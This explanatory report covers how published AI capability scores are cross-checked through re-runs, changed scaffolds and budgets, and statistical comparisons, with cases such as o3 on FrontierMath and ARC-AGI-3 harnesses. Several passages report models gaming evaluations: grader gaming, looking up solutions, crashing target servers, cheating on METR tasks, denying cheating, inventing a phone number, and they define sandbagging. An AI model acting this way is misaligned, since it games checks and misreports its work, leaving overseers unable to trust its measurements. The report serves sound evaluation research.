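# How reported AI capability results are cross-checked by independent elicitation and scaling laws

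## What a reported capability result claims and how it can mislead

A capability result is a finding that an AI system can, or cannot, do some kind of task. It is usually a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking. Companies publish such scores when they release a model, academics publish them in journals, and governments and specialist organisations run their own tests. Regulators, investors and the companies themselves then act on the scores. In cross-checking, an outsider examines whether a score can be trusted by repeating the test, changing its conditions, or comparing the result with other evidence about the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists verifying companies' claims first among the benefits of outside testing.

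### What a score leaves open

If a report states only that "model M scores 62% on benchmark B", a reader cannot tell which version of M the tester used, since companies sell large and small models under one family name and offer settings that switch extended reasoning on or off. The tester may have run all of B, a sample of it, or a corrected edition. M may have had only the question, or it may have had web search and several hours. The 62% may count only first attempts. A person or a program may have graded the answers.

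Most of a score can come from the number of attempts allowed. If a model solves a question with probability p on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) averages this chance over all the questions in a test to get pass@k. Suppose M has a 5% chance of solving each question in B on one attempt. Its score is 5% if the tester allows one attempt, and 62% if the tester allows nineteen and counts a question as solved when any attempt succeeds.

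Marking rules can matter as much. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model tried to cheat on some of the tasks. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR marked those attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. All three estimates come from the same set of runs, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement.

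Published papers often omit when and how a model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of the papers available in full text, 18.4% give the date of the test, and of those on reasoning models, 21.2% disclose whether reasoning was on. Yet an estimated half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models trailed the best model on the market at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model and is computed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, most of the test dates behind that figure are estimates, and the median gap is only 3.52 points among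 the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with an ECI score. The size of the lag is therefore less well established than the poor reporting. Gringras and Salahshoor also note that a finding about an old model may still hold for a new one.

### The basic terms

A model's *capability* is what it can do under the best conditions that someone could realistically give it, which may differ from what it did in one test. If M gets long multiplications wrong unaided but right with a calculator that any user could attach, long multiplication is within its capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the word more loosely, as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Many disputes over results are about which conditions should apply.

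*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show a capability, through prompting, tools, larger budgets or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). For example, a tester might rewrite the instructions after noticing that M keeps misreading B's answer format. Much of this work goes into the *scaffold* (often called a harness), the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. A scaffold for programming tests might give M a bug report, run the code M writes, return the error messages, and repeat until the code works or the attempt has cost ten dollars. That limit is part of the *test-time budget*, the tokens (fragments of words), attempts, hours or money that a model may use on a task during a test.

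*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If B's answer key was on a public website when the developer collected training text, M may reproduce answers it could not have worked out.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Keeping the same chips equally busy for twice as long doubles the training compute. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, training data or training compute. For example, suppose loss = a × C^(−0.05), where loss is the model's error in predicting text, a is a constant, C is the training compute and the exponent is invented for illustration. Ten times the compute would then lower the loss by about 11%.

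### Scores that are too high, and scores that are too low

A score can exceed a model's capability, and the best-known reason is contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers neither track nor disclose it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark item is also precise enough to train on. A developer can therefore train a model on questions similar to those in the test without using the test questions. This is harder to object to than contamination, but it also raises the score more than the model's capability.

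A developer can also enter a special version of the model, as Meta did in 2025 when it submitted an unreleased variant of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard. Or it can publish only its best runs. Testers can inflate a score unintentionally if they tune prompts on the test questions, because the prompts may fit only those questions. AISI guards against this by keeping separate tasks for tuning and testing.

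A result can also mislead because the model cheated. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the past test records of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model finds the answer during the test (for example, by looking up a walkthrough online), from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic marker without doing the task. They found successful cheating of one kind or the other in 0.1% to 0.3% of runs on two public benchmarks, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. The share was 4.8% on an internal cyber benchmark, because models crashed the target server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. These figures are all lower bounds.

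Attempts at cheating are more common than successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the rate across five models ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and is not aware of any cheating that it missed in its published capability results. A small share of cheating runs can still spoil a measurement if they fall on the most informative tasks. This happened when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

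The opposite error is *under-elicitation*, testing a model in a way that leaves it scoring below its capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early and much-cited case from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The original score had understated the model's capability by a factor of at least fourteen.

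Ordinary problems also lower scores. A CAPTCHA, a rate limit or an unreliable button on a web page may stop an agent that could otherwise finish a task, or the model may refuse the request because of its safety training. Small budgets also hide capabilities that larger ones would reveal. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one experiment, in which Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, at roughly $20,000, and nobody can repeat such a test hundreds of times to get an average.

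Lastly, the model may be *sandbagging*, which means scoring below its capability because someone trained or prompted it to, or because it chooses to. Unlike the other causes, sandbagging may be unaffected by better tools and larger budgets.

Both errors can affect the same score. Suppose B has 100 questions and M passes 62 of them, but ten of the passes come from memorised answers and fifteen of the failures come from a tool that kept timing out. Then M has shown that it can solve 52 questions. It might be able to solve 77, or more if some of the other 23 failures were also caused by something other than a lack of ability.

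### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A single success can show that a model is able to do a task. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound, because the model can do at least that much. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. That run showed that the task was possible, but not how often the agent would succeed or whether it could handle a harder app.

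A reported success sets a lower bound on a capability only if the success was legitimate. A model that copies the answer from a website has shown that it can search the web, which is not what the tester meant to measure. The outcome alone does not always reveal this, so someone has to read the log of what the model did. In the App Store run, the log showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review process. This barely weakens the claim that agents can build and publish apps, but it matters for whether they can be trusted to do so honestly. Asking the model cannot replace reading the log, because AISI found that models did not consistently admit to their attempts at cheating and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time.

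Failure is weaker evidence than success, partly for a statistical reason. If a model fails all K attempts, the highest success rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)^K = 0.05, or about 3/K when K is large. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies this rule to 128 attempts and gets a ceiling of about 2.3%. A model that succeeds 2.3% of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in a hundred further attempts, which is a serious risk if the task is breaking into a hospital's network and the attacker can keep trying. After a single failed attempt, the ceiling is 95%, so the tester has learned almost nothing.

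More attempts lower that ceiling, but only for the prompt, scaffold and settings that the tester used. With the old scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo would have stayed near 5% however many times the test was repeated. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its best, and they conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. If a model can draw every distinction its tester can draw, it can exactly reproduce the behaviour of a model that lacks the ability being tested. More effort from the same tester does not help in that case, but changing the tester can.

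Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by contrast, defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular setting. The evaluator specifies the measure, builds a similar or easier proxy task, elicits the best performance they can on it, and extrapolates from that to the original measure. The two views are closer than they look, because Barnett and Thiergart allow that, where the worry is human misuse, testers need only be better than any attacker at eliciting the capability. The main question is whether testers can ever know that they are. For most results, it is sensible to treat one failed test as very weak evidence that the capability is absent, and a long record of failures under varied and expensive elicitation as stronger evidence that still doesn't rule the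 capability out. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish their capability scores as lower bounds, together with the conditions of elicitation.

### Two families of check

Someone who doubts M's 62% can run *elicitation checks*, which vary how the capability is drawn out of the model, for example by running B again with the released version of M, changing the prompt, tools and budget, or fine-tuning M on similar tasks. These checks can catch a score that nobody else can reproduce and, above all, a score that is too low. Serious checks need extensive access to the model. AISI asks developers for a version without the usual safety training, a way to switch safeguards off, and the ability to fine-tune. Even with that access, the checks can miss some errors. If M memorised B's answers, a better scaffold will reproduce the inflated score,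 and only new questions will expose it.

*Consistency checks* compare the result with other evidence, without running the model. That evidence is the compute the developer had, the performance that scaling laws predict for that compute, M's scores on other tests, and the trend over time. An outsider can make many of these checks from published figures. If M scores very high on B but no better than its rivals on five similar benchmarks, contamination or special tuning becomes a likely explanation, which rerunning B would not have suggested. A consistency check can also raise a suspicion of sandbagging, because deliberately underperforming on a test doesn't change how much compute went into training the model.

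These comparisons cannot explain a mismatch. A score above the trend could come from a real advance in training methods or from leaked test answers, and telling them apart requires going back to the model. The comparisons are also imprecise. AISI has used training compute as a rough guide to which models are worth testing, and it acknowledges that this could miss some that pose a risk. Flaws in older results also affect the comparison. If everyone tested earlier models with poor scaffolds, a new model tested with an equally poor one will match the trend. The other evidence may also come from an interested party. When its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol broke down, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI.

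## Re-running a published test

The most direct elicitation check is to repeat a published test unchanged. The tester runs the same model on the same questions several times, with the same prompt, sampling settings and scorer, and compares the average score with the published one. A match makes it unlikely that the developer misreported the result or got it by luck. If the scores differ, the usual cause is a difference in some test condition, which the tester then has to identify.

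Companies sometimes change a score after publishing it. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and was back at 4.2% the next day. OpenAI also changed the score it listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 41 of the 43 problems in that tier are private, so the three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41. OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the scaffold and the run. Outsiders cannot repeat the hallucination test because it is internal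 to OpenAI, and two Stanford researchers complained that the accompanying documentation does not give the number of test items.

### Matching the conditions

Testers normally reach a model through an API, an interface that lets a program send it questions. Many providers sell API access to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models. It ran several open models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through two providers and below 40% through two others.

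The faults behind these gaps had nothing to do with the model's knowledge of science:

- Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived at once.
- Others sent back empty or truncated answers, or enforced a lower limit on length than they advertised.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the setting for reasoning effort when requests came through an intermediary, so OpenAI's open model gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.
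- A few answers ran past a ten-minute limit, or repeated themselves until they reached the maximum length.

Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if it still produced an error after three retries. It normally resolves such errors before publishing scores, so the experiment shows how inaccurate a careless test can be, rather than how much careful tests differ. Providers also served the new GLM-4.6 worse than the established Qwen3. Independent scores are therefore least reliable just after a model's release, when demand for them is highest.

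The interface can affect a model's score even when the developer hosts the model. On tau-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated customer, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that most testing software uses. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% from a similar change on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. These are the developers' own figures. If MiniMax's is right, an outsider using the standard interface could badly underestimate the model even with the correct questions and marking.

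Testers also have to decide how to score a model that doesn't return every answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, had this problem with OpenAI's o3. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 at its highest reasoning setting returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were correct. Counting the missing answers as wrong lowers the score to about 30%. The 82% figure is too generous because the puzzles that came back early were easier than the rest. The foundation kept both scores off its leaderboard.

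The same benchmark name can also cover different sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but some fail to run on some computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version with 484. The effect on scores is usually tiny. GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8% without the 16 tasks Epoch AI leaves out.

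Epoch AI compared several widely used testing libraries and found that their prompts and sampling settings differ even on a test as simple as GPQA Diamond. One library, from the research group EleutherAI, asks the model to think step by step and sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, to 0. Another, from OpenAI, requires a last line in a fixed format and uses a temperature of 0.5, while OpenAI's script for gpt-oss uses 1.0. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeating one setup produced similar variation. The prompt therefore matters little for a modern reasoning model on a test like this, though changing the scaffold affects scores on longer tasks much more.

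The scoring method can still distort the result. Epoch AI gives no marks on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format, and under this rule Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Such a score reflects how well the model follows formatting instructions as much as its scientific knowledge. When a second language model grades the answers or plays the customer, the choice of that model can also change the result considerably.

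### Eight published scores and eight outside runs

After matching the test conditions as closely as possible, the tester still has to decide how close the two scores should be. To address this, Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models were released between 2023 and 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's results, with an added column for the smallest gap that its method would have counted as significant.

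| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) | z | p | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 3.9 |
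| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 | 5.3 |

The method, a z-test, divides the gap between the two scores by the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited testing would give. For GPT-5, this is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 0.55. If the published score came from the same distribution as Epoch AI's, a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur only 5% of the time, and such a result is conventionally called significant. Under the same assumption, a gap at least as large as GPT-5's would occur 59% of the time (a p-value of 0.59). None of the eight gaps is significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare.

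The test is too imprecise to support much more than that. For GPT-5, a gap had to exceed 1.96 × 2.2 = 4.3 points to be statistically significant. The test would have detected a 3-point overstatement by OpenAI only about a quarter of the time, and an overstatement would have to be about 6 points to have an 80% chance of detection. The 95% confidence interval for the actual gap runs from −3.1 to 5.5 points, so finding no significant difference does not show that the two scores are equal. A few points could decide which company led on this benchmark in 2025, since the published scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lie within 1.8 points of one another.

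The direction of the gaps is slightly more informative than the individual tests. Six of the seven scores that developers published are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. Mistral did not publish a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed, which is not counted here. If each published score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch AI's, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. The pattern is at most a hint that developers test under slightly more favourable conditions or pick slightly better runs.

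More runs would not reduce the error much. A single run at 84.5% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.845 × 0.155 / 198), or about 2.6 points. Epoch AI tests most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and if all the error came from luck within each run, averaging 16 runs would cut it to about 0.6 points. Epoch AI's standard error for GPT-5 is 2.2 points. Most of the remaining error must come from having only 198 questions, since a different set of 198 might have been easier or harder for the model.

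The developer and the outsider used the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy set would raise both scores and leave the gap between them roughly unchanged. This kind of luck should not count against a finding that the scores differ, and a paired comparison removes it by comparing the two runs question by question. Suppose the developer's run gets 174 questions right (87.9%) and the outsider's gets 164 (82.8%). If the tester treats the runs as independent samples, the gap of about 5 points has a standard error of 3.5 points, and z is only 1.4, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. But suppose both runs were right on 160 questions and both were wrong on 20. They differ on the other 18, where the developer's run was right on 14 and the outsider's on 4. If the two setups were equally good, each of those 18 questions would be equally likely to favor either run, and a split at least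 as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen about 3% of the time, so the same two scores now differ significantly.

A paired comparison requires both sides' answers to every question. Epoch AI publishes logs of its own GPQA runs, but it had only one overall score for each model from the other side. Its z-test also assumes that score has no sampling error, and a paired comparison would correct this too.

A simple comparison is enough to detect a large gap. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. The difference is about 3.3 standard errors. Epoch AI attributes it to test settings but could not identify which ones, because organisations often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

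### When the outside score differs

The best-known gap of this kind concerns o3. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at Epoch AI, which built the benchmark. He believed that OpenAI had reported accurately but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the result before running its own test. An independent test was particularly desirable because, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges, OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions, except for 50 whose solutions Epoch AI was keeping back.

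OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for the model, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). That was 15 points below OpenAI's own score. If OpenAI used the 180 problems in the earlier edition of the test and Epoch AI used the 290 in the later one, the gap is about four times its standard error, which is too large for chance to explain.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the results may differ because OpenAI had a more powerful internal scaffold, used more test-time compute, or ran a different selection of problems. The model had also changed. OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview and that customers could not get the preview's level of test-time compute. On the foundation's ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the preview had scored 76% with limited compute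 and 88% with more, while the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. This comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training data but had not trained the released model on it directly.

OpenAI had announced two FrontierMath scores for o3. Glazer noted that one was 25% or more and the other 10% or less, and he was "pretty sure" that the public could not reach the higher level. Epoch AI's result was therefore close to OpenAI's lower score. The headline score may well have been accurate for the preview with a large budget, but it was a poor guide to the product that people could buy. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the gap came from the model, the scaffold, the budget or the choice of problems, because all four may have differed.

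Running the same problems again could not reveal that many of them were wrong, or whether o3 had been trained on any of them. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores on the new version are higher across the board, though the ranking of models is similar. Both o3 scores were therefore probably too low.

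The outsiders could identify the cause within days in the case of Llama 4 Maverick. The benchmark was LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison reported this ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025), then added a correction after noticing that Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". LMArena's operators said, in a statement that Willison reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. They added the public version to the site and changed their rules. The public version ranked 32nd, according to a user's post of 11 April reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

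Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version, as Forlini recounts. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results slightly. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get higher scores. His admission is not limited to LMArena, and outside runs on other tests neither confirm nor refute it. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Meta's published score for Maverick is 2.8 points above Epoch AI's, which is the largest excess in the table but well below the 5.5 points needed for significance.

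LMArena's operators exposed the substitution by testing the version that Meta had released to the public. If they had repeated the test with the experimental version, it would presumably have come near the top again, and they still would not have known whether voters were rewarding better answers or more attractive ones. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth under LMArena's separate statistical adjustment for style. That drop gives some evidence of why people preferred its answers.

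An exact re-run of IQuest-Coder's published test would have hidden the fault in it. The model has 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but outscored much larger ones on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which each task gives a model a real software project with a bug that human programmers have since fixed. According to The Decoder, an outside developer who posts as Xeophon found that the test environment apparently contained each project's complete history, including changes made after the bug report. The model could look up the human solution, and on some tasks it did.

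AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a technical review on a little-known website, reports an initial score of 81.4% and attributes the error to outdated copies of the test environment. The developer, IQuestLab, then reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. If those figures are right, the flaw raised the score by about 26 tasks out of 500. That is enough to change the model's rank among its competitors, but an outsider with only the two overall scores would find the difference barely statistically significant.

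Repeating IQuestLab's procedure exactly in its original environment would probably have given about 81% again, and the result would have seemed confirmed. An independently built environment is a better check in this respect. Epoch AI deletes all project history after the date of each bug report and cuts off network access, so a model cannot find the solution in either place. But it takes the tasks and their marking tests from SWE-bench, and it had estimated that 5% to 10% of them contain errors. Any of those errors that remain are also present in its re-runs.

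## Changing the prompt, the tools and the budget

An exact re-run of a test leaves in place whatever held the model back the first time. To find out how far a score lies below the model's capability, a tester has to change the wording of the instructions, the tools, the software that runs the model, or the model's budget. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such changes improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Other experiments have found almost no effect. The size of the effect depends largely on how well the original setup suited the model.

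### What a scaffold does during a task

By itself, a language model can only read its input and write a reply. When a test asks it to fix a bug or play a game, the scaffold does the rest, in a loop:

1. It assembles the model's input from the instructions, the task, a description of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. It sends this input to the model, along with settings such as how much reasoning the model may do before replying.
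3. It looks for an action in the reply, such as a command to run or a move in the game.
4. It carries out the action, usually inside an isolated computer system, and collects the result.
5. It adds the action and the result to the record. If the record has grown too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold deletes or summarises part of it.
6. It checks whether the model has submitted an answer or used up its budget. If neither has happened, the loop starts again.

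A poor choice at any of these steps can lower the score. Vague instructions may lead the model to answer in the wrong form. A scaffold may reject a correct command because of a stray space, or delete an old message containing a clue the model needs forty moves later.

METR uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, for most of its time-horizon measurements. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe adds stages before each action. One copy of the model proposes a strategy, several more suggest actions, and others compare the suggestions. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action. Products for programmers, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are also scaffolds. Their instructions are much longer and tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each company has tuned its product to its own models.

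### Designing a comparison

Suppose model M scores 50% on a set of programming tasks in a plain ReAct loop. A tester reads some of the failed runs, suspects that M loses track of long tasks, and gives it a note-taking tool. To learn whether the tool helps, the tester should run the same version of M on the same tasks with and without the tool, and change nothing else. If the tester also raises the token limit, an improvement could come from either change. The tester should run each task several times in both setups, so that the results can be compared task by task.

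AISI's protocol is a checklist that its research teams follow in elicitation experiments. The teams should establish a baseline, decide in advance on the type of analysis, and run a small pilot. They should fix glaring failures, make sure the model can use its tools properly, and try standard prompting techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. They also report changes that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

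*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends using the same marking criteria and graders for every model. Whether models should also share a prompt depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know what each model can do may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits one model can hide another's ability.

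The network describes tuning a setup on the same tasks that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It can inflate the score even when no prompt is better than another. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on 50 tasks, and every prompt gives M exactly a 50% chance on each task. By chance, the ten scores will have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the highest will be about 61% on average. If the tester reports that score, the chosen prompt will seem to have added 11 points, but the gain will disappear on new tasks.

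To prevent this, the network suggests dividing the tasks into three groups that do not overlap:

- two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves
- 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which the tester does not look at until tuning is over

Dividing the tasks makes the final score less precise. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and the tester keeps 25 for the final score, a run that scores 50% has a standard error of 10 points, so the test will often miss a real gain of that size. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb because the absolute number of tasks in each group is what matters.

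Testers also need a rule for failures they discover in the final test. METR (2024) distinguishes spurious failures from real ones. If a tool crashes for reasons unrelated to the model, the tester may repair the fault and run the task again, or count the run as a success. If the model made a mistake, the tester may use the tuning tasks to try to prevent such mistakes, but has to accept any that still occur in the final test. METR allows either treatment when fixing a failure involves a trade-off. Rerunning failed runs or counting them as successes can only raise the score, so a tester who does this should look just as carefully for successes that the model obtained by cheating.

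### ARC-AGI-3 under two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in the ARC Prize Foundation's series, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The model has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it plays, measured by how many actions it takes compared with people.

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the way the official scaffold kept its record of the game. After every action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record passed 175,000 characters,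 the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages, including Sol's early moves.

OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, a technique called compaction. On the public set of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The 38.3% reflects both changes, so it does not show how much each contributed.

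The foundation itself later found a similar effect in a newer model, so the evidence does not come only from a company with an obvious interest in finding that the test was unfair to its model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra on games that the foundation does not publish, at six levels of reasoning effort and with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. The last column, which is not in ARC Prize's table, gives the difference between the two scores.

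| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score (%) | Provider Adapter cost | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 | 80.5 |
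| none | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The scaffold mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness. If that setting stops all private reasoning, there was none to preserve in that run, so most of the 61.5-point difference must have come from something else, probably the handling of long conversations.

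The Provider Adapter also cost less than the Standard harness at every level. On the games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. A smaller budget therefore does not explain the Standard harness's lower score.

Small differences within the table mean little, because ARC Prize bases each published result on a single run. For example, Astra's Standard score is lower with low effort than with none, but that could be chance. A gap of 36 to 80 points at all six effort levels is much less likely to be due to chance.

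ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies. Every model gets the same minimal interface, which supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and must decide for itself what to write down. The foundation believes a future AI with human-level generality should be able to cope with this. It also wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers who built a scaffold around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University that supports this concern. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

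OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use the model. It trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, and they run that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A scaffold that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions that users of those products don't encounter. The common interface may not have been neutral either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had accessed Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

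François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's argument. The Decoder reports that he still rules out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer if testers report the settings and the cost. These criteria would exclude the hand-built scaffold in the Duke test and allow both of OpenAI's changes.

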